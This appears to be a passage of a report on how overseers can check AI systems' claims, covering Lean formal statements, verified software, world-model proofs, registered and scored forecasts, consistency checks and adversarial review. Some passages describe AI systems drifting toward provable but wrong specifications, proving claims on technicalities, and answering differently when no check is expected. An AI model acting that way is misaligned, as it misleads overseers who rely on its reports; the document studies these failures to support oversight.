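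This was a minor worry for the Riemann hypothesis because, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities, experts in both Lean and number theory had carefully vetted Mathlib's version of it. The Hodge conjecture, an open problem about shapes defined by polynomial equations, is a much harder case. When Buzzard wrote his post, a proposed formal statement of it needed more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib, because Mathlib did not yet define some of the objects involved.

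The same problem arises with the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that AI has already formalized. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations of a cube, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. According to the theorem, each finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. In October 2026 the company Axiom published a Lean proof, which its *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts at about 43.1 million lines.

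The theorem's meaning depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. These include the definitions of all the sporadic groups, most of which Mathlib still lacks. The largest of these groups, the Monster, has about 8 × 10^53 elements, so nobody can check its definition by listing them. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups' definitions carefully.

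### When a proof supports its own statement

Buzzard added that "by far the strongest evidence" for the statement was that Axiom's code proved it. This is reasonable for this theorem, although it sounds circular. If the definition of the Monster accidentally described some other group, the real Monster would be missing from the list, the classification would be false, and no proof of it could pass a sound kernel. Most slips in the definitions of the sporadic groups would have this effect.

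Some errors in the formal statement would leave it provable. If the list included an extra group, it would still contain every finite simple group. If the definition of "simple" were too narrow, the theorem would be easier to prove because it would cover fewer groups. Axiom's account gives some evidence against a drastic error of this kind. The project followed the known mathematical route and had to resolve 34 noteworthy problems in the published arguments, which would be surprising if a bad definition had made the theorem trivial. But AI systems sometimes write long proofs of easy statements, so the proof's length alone is weak evidence.

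The same reasoning can lead to the opposite conclusion for an open problem. Suppose an overseer is 90% sure that a formal statement is right before an AI system tries to prove it. If the statement formalizes a known theorem, the system might prove a correct version 90% of the time and a wrong version only 5% of the time, since most errors make the statement false. By Bayes' rule, a proof then raises the overseer's confidence to 99.4%.

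If the problem is open and very hard, the system might prove a correct version of the statement 1% of the time and a wrong version 20% of the time, because some errors make the statement easy to prove. A proof would then lower an overseer's confidence that the statement is correct from 90% to 31%. At the same rates, an overseer who was 99.99% sure beforehand would still be 99.8% sure afterwards. This is why it matters so much that experts vet the statement of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone proves it, though these numbers are only illustrative.

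The argument also weakens if the AI system can change the definitions while it looks for a proof, because it may drift toward a version it can prove, even with no intention to deceive. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, showing the agent Lean's error messages raised the share of statements that compiled by 49 percentage points, but nearly half of that gain came from statements that failed the test of meaning. The mathematician Terence Tao warned in February 2026 that subtle errors can let a system prove a claim on a technicality, particularly if AI also wrote the formal statement.

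### Checking the statement

The most direct remedy is for an expert to read the statement and every definition it depends on, which is usually far less work than reading the proof. *Lean Atlas* (2026) describes a tool that selects the definitions that can affect a theorem's meaning and omits everything used only in the proof. For the classification, the file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti. Cutting these to 5,600 helps greatly, but still leaves a specialist with as much to read as a small book.

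Experts also miss differences between a theorem and its formal version. In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) describe a Lean theorem, from a collection that experts had curated, that covered only complex vector spaces, although the textbook's theorem covered real ones too.

AI reviewers are not yet a substitute. Feng and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 296 faulty statements, along with the context needed to judge them. It found all the defects in only 34% of the statements, and in under 5% of those with at least two defects. One defect is enough to reject a statement, so the model is more useful for flagging faulty statements than these figures suggest. But an author who repaired only the defects it reported would often leave others.

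Simpler programs can catch some mistakes with little effort. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes tests that search for counterexamples and for conditions that nothing can satisfy, since a theorem with impossible conditions is true whatever it concludes. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026), on a project in the theory of quantum computing, adds a test that flags theorems whose assumptions look too much like their conclusions.

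Extra assumptions are easy to miss without such tests. GPT-5.6 Sol spent eight days formalizing an algebra paper in Lean, and two branches of the main theorem ended up relying on assumptions that did not follow from the paper's own. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) reports that only a later comparison with the manuscript revealed this.

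An overseer who sets the statement before work on the proof begins can prevent the system from changing the goal. Rute called for ready-made challenge files for many open problems, and *lean eval*, a collection of Lean problems, keeps each statement in a file that solvers are not supposed to edit. *AI4SLT* (2026), on a project in statistical learning theory, recommends that people review every statement before an AI tries to prove it. In that project, three false statements survived several rounds of the AI's own review. The AI kept restructuring its proofs, and a person eventually constructed counterexamples to the statements.

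This works best for famous problems. In the discussion that Rute started, Timothy Chow thought an obscure lemma in a new paper would be much harder to handle, because an average referee would struggle to confirm that the Lean version matched the written one. Nobody can prepare a challenge file for a theorem not yet thought of, so an AI system that comes up with its own conjectures will often supply the statement as well as the proof.

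Shared libraries reduce the work, because one careful review of a definition can serve every later theorem that uses it. A definition also gains credibility as people prove familiar facts about it. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) argues for building such a library at high quality instead of formalizing everything as fast as possible. It also found that many of the papers in OpenAI's release differed from their Lean versions in subtle or significant ways.

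In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) go further and call specification one of three fatal flaws in automated proof. In their view, mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticizing and using it. This seems too strong for proofs, which a kernel can check without any such process, but it describes fairly well how people come to trust a definition.

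An overseer can speed up that process by asking for known consequences. If Tau Ceti's definition of the Monster is right, it should be possible to prove in Lean that the group is simple and has the expected number of elements. Höhn (2026), in *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean*, constructs 15 of the 26 sporadic groups and proves such facts about them. But different groups can be the same size. Two of the infinite families contain such pairs, and Höhn tells them apart by counting the types of symmetry that cancel out when applied twice. Each proof rules out some wrong definitions, and the overseer has to judge when the remaining ones are too far-fetched to worry about.

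A stronger test is to have two teams formalize the same claim separately and then prove the two versions equivalent. A Lean proof that Höhn's 15 groups match the groups of the same names in Tau Ceti would be good evidence for both sets of definitions, though both could repeat the same mistake from the literature. The Lean proof linking the Riemann hypothesis to Robin's inequality provided a similar test. Robin's inequality uses only divisors, logarithms and a few constants, so a reader who cannot judge the definition of Riemann's function can check the statement of Robin's inequality instead.

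An equivalence proof can be uninformative, because any two proved theorems trivially imply each other: a proof of either one can ignore the other. The proof involving Robin's inequality avoided this problem because it was found while the Riemann hypothesis was still unproved. Zhang and colleagues' method for comparing Lean statements also checks that each proof uses the statement it starts from. It showed that 113 of 183 pairs were equivalent and could not settle the other 70. If a search for an equivalence proof fails, an overseer should examine the two statements more closely, because the failure doesn't prove that they differ.

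### Proofs about software

Programmers can also state in Lean what a program should do and prove that it does so. In early 2026, AI agents rewrote zlib, a widely used data compression library, in Lean and proved theorems about the new version, called lean-zip. The slide deck *Lean* (De Moura, 2026) presents one of the main theorems, which is that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte, at any compression level, and then decompressing it returns the original. Testing could never establish this because there are too many possible inputs to check.

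But a program that left all data unchanged would also satisfy this theorem. The theorem does not require that the files get smaller, that the program is fast or that other programs can open its output. It also does not cover damaged or malicious files, because it concerns only files that lean-zip's own compressor made. Lean-zip has other proofs and passed zlib's test suite, which gives the overseer more evidence, but each of these properties needs evidence of its own.

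kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a later experiment in which a programmer removed the theorems and documentation, so that a Claude agent would not know the code was verified, and set the agent to attack it. The agent used fuzzing, running the program on huge numbers of strange inputs to see whether it would break. After 105 million runs, it had found no memory errors in the verified code but two bugs outside it.

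One bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, about which nobody had proved anything. A 156-byte file could list its contents as exabytes of data, and the program would crash trying to reserve that much memory. The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs to run, which the proofs had assumed worked. The runtime added 24 bytes to the amount of memory a program requested. If the request was close to the largest number the computer could store, the total wrapped around to a tiny number, and the program could write far beyond the space it had reserved.

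The result is encouraging for verified code. It also means that before relying on a proof about software, an overseer should ask which parts of the program the proof covers, which inputs it allows and what it assumes about everything the program runs on. De Moura argues that AI can write the code, the proofs and a first draft of the specification, but that people still have to confirm that the specification matches what they meant.

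The slides also suggest a way to make this easier. A person writes a short, slow program that is easy to understand, and the AI writes a fast one and proves that the two always give the same result. In de Moura's example, the person wrote three lines and the AI wrote 70. This works well for sorting a list or compressing a file. It is less helpful for a program that decides which patients need urgent care, because no short program captures what the hospital wants.

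### Proofs about the physical world

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed using proofs to control the risks of AI systems that act in the physical world. Their approach has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof certificate that the system meets the specification, according to the world model.

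The proof may establish a limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling it out.

Suppose engineers apply this to an AI-designed nuclear waste store. The world model might describe how the canisters corrode and how groundwater moves through the rock. The specification might limit how much radioactive material reaches nearby wells within 10,000 years. An AI system could then prove that its design stays below the limit, and a kernel could check the proof today. But a specification that covers only wells would allow a leak into a river, and a world model without earthquakes would make the store look safer than it is.

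The main objection is that the proof is only as good as the world model. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that proofs can at best cover rough approximations of the physical world, and that many of the most worrying threats are too complex to model well enough. A simple inequality shows how much this matters:

P(harm) ≤ P(harm, if the model is adequate) + P(the model is inadequate)

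If a proof shows that the risk is at most one in a million when the proof's model is accurate, but there is a 5% chance that the model leaves out something important, the overseer can be sure only that the overall risk is no more than about 5%. A better proof would barely change that figure, so further work should go into the model.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the guarantee is relative to the model. But every other method also depends on assumptions about the world. Engineers who test a system assume that future conditions will resemble the tests, and they often leave this unstated. A written model at least gives critics specific assumptions to challenge. This advantage shrinks if an AI system writes a model too long for anyone to read.

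The model also doesn't have to be exact. If a proof holds for every corrosion rate up to ten times the highest ever measured, engineers don't need to know the true rate. But a very cautious model may rule out every affordable design, and no margin protects against a process nobody thought to include.

Another safeguard is to monitor the system after deployment and switch to a simple backup when measurements differ from the model's predictions. This suits a robot arm that can stop safely within a second. It is much less useful for a sealed waste store if the first sign of trouble is contaminated water centuries later.

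The proposal therefore looks strongest for machines whose behavior engineers already predict well, such as power grids and aircraft controls, and weakest for claims about how people will respond to a new technology. AI systems can now write millions of lines of Lean proofs in days, but this does little to change where the proposal is strong or weak, because a world model can be trusted only after it correctly predicts measurements that nobody used to build it.

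## Registered predictions: testing a claim by what it forecasts

An overseer can compare a model's predictions with new measurements without understanding how the model works. This test works for any claim with observable consequences. A registered prediction is a forecast that a person or AI system records and time-stamps before anyone knows the outcome, so that nobody can change it afterwards.

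Take the AI system that reports early disease in retinal photographs where an eye doctor sees nothing. If it is right, these patients should develop visible damage more often than others. A test could go like this:

1. The system picks 20 patients whose photographs look healthy to doctors and gives each a 90% chance of visible damage within two years. The rival explanation is that it has noticed nothing beyond age and blood sugar, which would put each patient's risk at 50%.
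2. The system's developer seals the list, and the overseer records the date.
3. Two years later, doctors who have not seen the list examine the patients.
4. The overseer scores the forecasts by a rule that everyone agreed at the start, including what counts as damage and what happens if a patient drops out.
5. The overseer publishes every result, including the misses.

### Sealing a forecast

The list has to stay secret because a doctor who knew which patients the system had picked might look harder for damage in them. A commitment scheme lets the developer fix the forecasts now and reveal them later. The developer writes them in a file, adds a long random string, and runs the file through a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short fingerprint. The developer publishes only the fingerprint, then releases the file after the examinations so that anyone can recompute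 the fingerprint and check whether it matches.

The scheme is binding because nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same fingerprint. The random string keeps the forecasts hidden. If the file contained only "yes" or "no" without that string, a reader could hash both words and see which one matched.

The fingerprint also needs a date that people can trust. This can come from a public registry or a blockchain, a shared ledger whose past entries are very hard to alter. *Foresight Arena* (2026) describes a blockchain-based benchmark for AI forecasters. Where secrecy doesn't matter, an open record is simpler. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) compares forecasts from experts, an online crowd and AI systems, includes the AI systems' reasoning, and shows which questions changed after the forecasts were made.

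### Scores that reward honesty

The Brier score of a yes-or-no forecast is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. *Foresight Arena* reports that on ForecastBench, a large set of questions about real events, average scores are about 0.121 for the general public and 0.096 for superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments.

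Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but reports p. Their expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and the first is zero only if p equals q, so the forecaster does best by reporting what they believe. Such a score is called a proper scoring rule. The plain gap between p and y is not proper, because a forecaster who believes 70% would expect a gap of 0.42 from reporting 70% and only 0.30 from reporting 100%.

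The logarithmic score is ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it doesn't, and higher is better. The expected score is highest where q/p = (1 − q)/(1 − p), which again means p = q. This score penalizes false certainty much more than the Brier score does. A forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens scores minus infinity, whereas the worst possible Brier score is 1.

Both rules depend on the forecaster wanting a good average score. In a contest with a single prize, a forecaster can benefit from exaggerating, because bold forecasts raise the chance of finishing first as well as last.

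### What 18 hits out of 20 are worth

Suppose that 18 of the 20 patients develop damage. Each hit multiplies the odds in favor of the AI's theory by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and each miss multiplies them by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2:

1.8^18 × 0.2^2 ≈ 1,570

The evidence therefore favors the AI's theory over the rival by about 1,570 to 1. The natural logarithm of this ratio, 7.4, equals the gap between the two theories' total logarithmic scores. With 16 hits, the ratio would fall to about 19 to 1. With 14 hits, the evidence would favor the rival by about 4 to 1, even though most of the predictions would have come true, because a theory that gives each prediction a 90% chance should rarely miss six times in 20.

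The result depends heavily on the rival's forecasts. If the rival gave each patient an 80% chance of damage, 18 hits would favor the AI's theory by only 2 to 1. So the overseer should look for consequences that would be surprising if the claim were false.

The ratio also doesn't rule out a third theory that makes the same predictions. Suppose a hospital uses a particular camera for patients it already considers at high risk. A system that had learned to recognize that camera could pick the same 20 patients without detecting anything in the retina. The test would show that its forecasts are accurate, but the overseer would need photographs from other cameras to find out why.

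Multiplying the ratios assumes that the predictions are independent. If the 20 predictions were about both eyes of ten patients, and each patient's two eyes always had the same result, there would be only ten independent predictions, nine right and one wrong. The ratio would be about 40 to 1. In an extreme case, all 18 hits might follow from one fact and both misses from another. The overseer would then have one hit and one miss, which favor the rival by nearly 3 to 1.

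Choosing which forecasts to publish can do even more damage. Someone who gives 50% to each of 200 events can expect about 100 to happen, and can easily publish 18 of those forecasts alongside only 2 that failed. Sealing the forecasts doesn't prevent this, because a fingerprint proves that a file existed on a certain date but doesn't prove it was the only one. Someone who guesses 20 outcomes by coin toss has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of getting at least 18 right. If they seal 5,000 such lists and open only the best, the chance that it has at least 18 right is 63%.

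Success stories from prediction markets have the same problem. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Scott Alexander recounts meeting a founder whose AI had reportedly turned $35 into $2 million in seven months of betting. Alexander believes the story, and the skill may be real, but how strongly the story supports that depends on how many other people tried the same thing and lost. An overseer can guard against uncounted failures by accepting forecasts only through one registry, counting every entry, and treating any sealed file that stays unopened as a miss.

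### Blind tests of protein structure

Biologists have run such a registry since 1994. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which is hard to work out from the chain. Every two years, the organizers of CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, ask laboratories to suggest targets whose structures they are about to solve by experiment. They publish only the targets' sequences, and research groups submit predicted shapes before the measured ones become public. Independent assessors then compare the two. Assessors may not compete in the part of the experiment they judge, and groups that don't describe their methods get no recognition. In 2024, more than 100 groups submitted over 120,000 predictions for more than 150 targets.

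These tests made it clear when prediction had really improved. According to CASP, groups computed the folds of most proteins correctly for the first time in 2018. In 2020, many predicted structures rivaled experimental ones in accuracy. The advance came mainly from deep learning, above all from Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2. Nobody could trace step by step how its network arrived at a shape, but biologists could compare the shape with the measured one. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that by 2024 there was no group of targets for which every method got the basic fold of a single protein domain wrong, though irregular regions and shape changes caused by neighboring chains remained difficult.

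CASP has also shown that some researchers exaggerated when they claimed that deep learning had solved the structures of RNA and DNA as well. In the 2024 round, deep learning methods usually predicted these structures no better than older methods did, and both failed badly when no related structure was already known.

The latest results came out at the end of November 2026. 毛 and 杨 (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, report that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin took first place in several categories, including immune complexes (such as an antibody attached to its target), which CASP had described as a major area of failure. A first place shows that the team beat its competitors, but a drug designer also needs to know how far its predicted structures were from the measured ones. The team's software runs several prediction programs and selects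 among their answers, which is harmless because the selection happens before anyone sees the measured structure.

CASP also asks groups to estimate the errors in their own models, and has found these estimates consistently reliable for proteins. This helps someone who has a predicted structure that no laboratory has measured. But this field is unusually well suited to testing predictions. The measured structures arrive within months, are plentiful, and come from laboratories with no stake in any one prediction.

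### AI forecasters and human experts

Forecasts about politics, business and science are harder to test, because the questions vary more and the answers come more slowly. The forecasting platform Metaculus has run tournaments between AI systems and experienced human forecasters since 2024. In spring 2026, 173 AI systems answered 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten human experts answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so the AI systems could not copy them. Metaculus chose ten systems for the AI team by their results on the other questions, so that lucky answers on the shared questions could not affect the selection.

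The table shows how the AI team scored against the experts. Zero would mean that the two teams did equally well.

| Tournament | AI team's average score per question | Statistically clear win for the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
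| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer figures come from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. A gap as small as 0.26 could easily be chance (p = 0.935), but that doesn't prove the teams are equal. In spring, for example, the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so a modest advantage for either side was still possible. Four of the ten experts still beat every individual AI system in the summer, down from nine of ten in the spring.

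ForecastBench's results are similar but easier to dispute. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July 2026. The leading system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets. But the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and it acknowledges that the statistical adjustment for this gets less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that those superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss and update them. This objection is sound, though Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions.

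A more serious worry is that a system can earn an excellent score by repeating what a crowd already believes. Good Judgment points out that forecasts from one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Dominus (2026) compared 527 ForecastBench entrants with the prices available to them and found that 442 did worse than the price, and that none did better after allowing for the number of comparisons. Copying the price is good forecasting if the overseer only wants a probability. But a score earned that way is much weaker evidence about claims humans cannot check, because no crowd has priced those claims.

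Combining AI systems helps only up to a point. In the summer tournament, a team of all 274 systems scored −12.08 against the experts, far worse than the team of ten. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) cites evidence that forecasts from leading models can be highly correlated, so agreement among five of them may be only slightly stronger evidence than one model's forecast.

In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments by simulating their participants. The correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.85. It was 0.90 for experiments still unpublished when the model's training data ended, which makes memorized answers an unlikely explanation. A high correlation means that the model ranked the effects well, but it doesn't show that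 the predicted sizes were right, because doubling every prediction would leave the correlation unchanged.

Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues (2024) gave models and neuroscientists pairs of abstracts, one real and one with the result altered, and asked which was real. The models chose correctly 81% of the time and the neuroscientists 63%. Picking between two finished abstracts is easier than stating a result in advance, and the altered text might contain clues that it was changed. In both studies the experiments were already over. A stronger test would have the model seal its predictions before the researchers collect any data.

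### Questions without an outcome

An overseer can find some errors without waiting for an outcome. If an AI system gives a 3% chance that a waste store leaks within 1,000 years and a 2% chance that it leaks within 10,000 years, at least one figure is wrong, because any leak within 1,000 years is also a leak within 10,000. The overseer can discover this inconsistency in an afternoon by asking the two questions in separate sessions.

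Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed checking whether a model's answers are consistent with each other in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). This can expose errors even when nobody knows the right answer, because logic often limits which answers can be true together. They found that a chess engine gave opposing evaluations to equivalent positions, and that GPT-4 forecast sports records that got worse over time, although a record can only improve or stay the same.

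Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, use three such rules:

- The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1.
- The probabilities of a full set of mutually exclusive outcomes must also add up to 1.
- If one event implies another, it cannot be more probable. A candidate cannot be likelier to win by at least 5% than by at least 1%.

If a system contradicts itself by giving 70% to an event and 50% to its opposite, and would buy bets at those odds, a trader could sell it both bets for $1.20 and pay out only $1 whatever happened. Paleka and colleagues used the size of this guaranteed profit to measure inconsistency, and found that more consistent AI forecasters also tended to have better Brier scores.

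But consistent forecasts can still be wrong. A system that assumed the climate would never change could forecast the next century without contradicting itself. Yuan and colleagues tested several ways of removing contradictions from the forecasts of a system based on GPT-5.1. Simply asking a language model to reconcile the forecasts removed every contradiction but made the Brier score 4% worse. Mathematically adjusting the forecasts to the nearest consistent set also removed every contradiction, and improved the score by about 3%. A model they trained to reconcile forecasts using the reasoning behind each one improved the score the most, by 9%, although it left some contradictions in place.

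A consistency check can therefore give an overseer reason to reject a forecast, but little reason to accept one. Here too, the overseer should keep some consistency rules out of the system's training and reserve them for the check.

### From a good record to an uncheckable claim

The hardest step is using a record of checkable forecasts to judge a claim that cannot be checked. Suppose a system has forecast 1,000 events well and now gives a 99% chance that a waste store will not leak for 10,000 years. If the 1,000 questions were a random sample of everything the system answers, ordinary statistics would let the overseer apply this record to the new forecast. But the overseer could check those questions only because their answers were visible early, so the sample could not have included the question about the waste store.

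An AI's forecasting record supports a new forecast only as far as the same abilities produced both. Sometimes there is good reason to think that past results bear on a new case. Nobody has watched carbon-14 decay for its half-life of about 5,700 years, but physicists trust the figure because the same law describes substances that decay in seconds, days and decades. A good record on elections and share prices has no such connection to a forecast of how metal will corrode.

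A forecasting record that is good overall can still be poor on some subjects. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. The forecasts were well calibrated in general, meaning that events given a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. An overseer should ask for a system's record on the subject at hand and be wary of the overall average.

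A short-term forecasting record may do little to show which long-term forecast to trust. A 2022 tournament on threats to humanity brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the two groups on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found them about equally accurate overall, so their records gave no reason to prefer either extinction estimate.

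This is normal when delays are long. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the ForecastBench questions with known answers are mostly those with the shortest horizons. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) explains that forecasters do well on short-term questions by assuming that things change slowly, a habit that may mislead them over decades. For the waste store, engineers can register predictions about how much metal corrodes in five years. A failure would count heavily against the model, but a success would provide little evidence about a process that begins after 500 years.

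Leaked answers can also inflate the record. Developers often test a system on past events to avoid waiting, but the outcomes may have been in its training data or may turn up in its searches. FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, found no sign of foreknowledge in a sample of one model's searches, but could not rule out that the model had an advantage because its training ended closer to the test dates. Questions about the future avoid this problem if nobody already knows the answer. For example, a prediction about an unpublished experiment is a fair test only if the system cannot access the laboratory's files.

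Rare disasters provide little evidence for scoring forecasts. Suppose one system puts the yearly chance of a dam failure at 1% and another puts it at 0.1%. A hundred years without a failure would favor the second system by only about 2.5 to 1, and a single failure would then outweigh that evidence, because it favors the first by 10 to 1. A system that tends to answer "no" will also look accurate on questions where the answer is usually "no". *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a 2024 study that attributed the apparent accuracy of Google's PaLM 2 model to this tendency. The overseer can pool many dams, or score forecasts of near misses and smaller faults, though those forecasts help only if small faults lead to large ones as the theory assumes.

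Some forecasts change the outcome they predict. If an AI system announces that a bank has an 80% chance of failing, depositors may withdraw their money and bring the bank down. A warning about an epidemic may lead to precautions that prevent it, making a good forecast look wrong. Keeping a forecast secret until the outcome is known stops it from affecting the outcome, but then nobody can act on the warning. Overseers can instead ask the AI for two forecasts, one for if they act and one for if they don't, although they will only observe one of the two outcomes. When the stakes are low enough, they can decide at random whether to act in some cases, which lets them score both kinds of forecast fairly.

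All these problems can arise with an honest system. A system that behaves differently when it expects no check is a worse problem, because a longer record doesn't help. It could forecast Tesla's deliveries carefully for years and still give a slanted answer about the waste store, which nobody will score. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because training that rewards only answers with known outcomes doesn't reward accuracy in the others.

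Surprise audits are a partial remedy. Many claims can be checked with enough time and money, for example by running a two-year trial or hiring a laboratory. If a system makes 1,000 such claims, 50 of them false, and the overseer picks 50 at random for a full investigation, the chance of catching at least one false claim is about 93%. The overseer should pick the claims only after the system has answered, so that it can't predict which ones will be audited. The audits also show whether the system's record on easily checked questions predicted its accuracy on harder ones, which is the closest an overseer can get to testing that inference directly. But a forecast about the next 10,000 years can't be audited, and the system can identify such questions when it answers them.

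## Adversarial replication: paying others to find the error

An overseer who can't wait for an outcome can still pay people to look for mistakes in the work behind a claim. In adversarial replication, outsiders get everything they need to test a result, along with a reason to want it to fail. Ordinary peer review offers little of either, because referees usually read a paper without redoing the work and gain nothing by finding a mistake.

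Suppose an AI system analyzes 50,000 hospital records and reports that a blood pressure drug halves the risk of dementia. A second team could confirm that the system didn't make up the number by rerunning its code on the same records. But if the code counts patients who died young as having avoided dementia, the rerun will repeat that mistake.

The team could instead try to reach the result by another route, such as writing their own analysis or using records from another country. A bug in the original code can't affect the new answer, but both analyses could still rely on the same wrong assumption. For example, if doctors mostly prescribe the drug to healthier patients, both may show a benefit the drug doesn't have. If the two answers differ, the overseer still has to find out which is wrong.

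A reviewer earns a reward for showing one serious fault in the claim and doesn't need to offer a better answer. A failed attack is harder to interpret, because the reviewer may have searched badly or there may have been nothing to find. A good protocol helps the overseer tell which happened.

### Setting up the attack

The developer first commits to an exact claim and releases the data, code, prompts and logs, including those of failed attempts. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah audited two AI systems that carry out research and write it up. They looked for four faults: choosing convenient benchmarks, leaking test data into training, misusing measures of success, and picking the best result after seeing them all. These faults were much easier to detect from the logs and code than from the finished papers. For example, a paper can look the same whether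 its author ran one experiment or reported the best of fifty.

The overseer then chooses reviewers who don't share the author's model, employer or hopes for the result. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a database of these problems, objected that the model had only found solutions in existing papers he hadn't known about (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Rerunning GPT-5 would not have exposed the mistake, but a reviewer offered a reward for disproving the claim would probably have started by searching for earlier solutions.

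A reward paid only for finding faults may attract nobody. Suppose a careful check takes $2,000 of a specialist's time, the claim has a 2% chance of containing a serious fault, and the specialist has a 50% chance of catching it if it exists. The specialist would earn the reward in only 1% of checks, so it would have to exceed $200,000 to make up for the time spent. The more reliable the AI, the larger the reward has to be. The ERROR project at the University of Bern avoids this problem by paying reviewers a fee for each published paper they check, plus a bonus that depends on how serious the errors are.

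It also helps if the overseer plants errors in the documents before the review and keeps a sealed list of them. If each document contains one planted error that a specialist catches half the time, a $4,000 reward covers the $2,000 cost of looking, on average.

The planted faults also measure how well the reviewers search. If the reviewers catch 12 of 20, their catch rate is about 60%, though with so few faults the 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to 81%. If they also find six faults that nobody planted, the best estimate is that there were 6/0.6 = 10 unplanted faults and that four remain unfound.

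This estimate assumes that planted faults are as hard to find as real ones. A reversed inequality is easy to plant and fairly easy to spot, but a citation to a real paper that doesn't quite contain the stated theorem is much harder to spot. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues avoided artificial faults in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) by collecting 100 mathematics papers with 109 errors that the papers' authors had later corrected. But such a collection leaves out errors that nobody has noticed, which are probably the hardest to find.

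Finally, everyone agrees in advance on who settles disputes and what counts as a serious fault. This prevents an author from dismissing every objection as minor, and a reviewer from claiming the reward for a typo. A small deposit with each report, returned if the report is upheld or made in good faith, discourages people from submitting thousands of AI-written complaints. In mathematics, whoever settles the dispute can also ask for a Lean proof of the disputed step.

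### Reviewers who miss the same thing

If each of five independent reviewers catches a fault half the time, the chance that it survives all five is (1/2)^5, or 3.1%. But suppose that 10% of faults are invisible to all five reviewers, perhaps because they learned the subject from the same flawed textbook. The chance of survival is then

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/2)^5 = 12.8%

A sixth reviewer of the same kind lowers this only to 11.4%, and adding more cannot bring it below 10%. If the sixth reviewer instead had different training and caught half of all faults, including half of those the others cannot detect, it would fall to 6.4%.

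This can happen even when every fault is detectable. If each reviewer catches 90% of the easy faults and 10% of the hard ones, and there are equal numbers of both, each reviewer still catches half of the faults on average. Yet all five reviewers miss almost 30% of the faults, and nearly all of those are hard ones.

Reviewers with the same blind spots can also look more thorough than they are. Suppose one reviewer finds ten faults, another finds eight, and four are on both lists. The second reviewer found 40% of the first one's faults, so their eight are probably about 40% of the total, which would be 20. Together they have found 14, leaving about six. If shared blind spots had raised the overlap to seven, the same reasoning would give a total of only 11.4. The pair would have found 11 faults, so the review would seem almost complete even if there were really 20.

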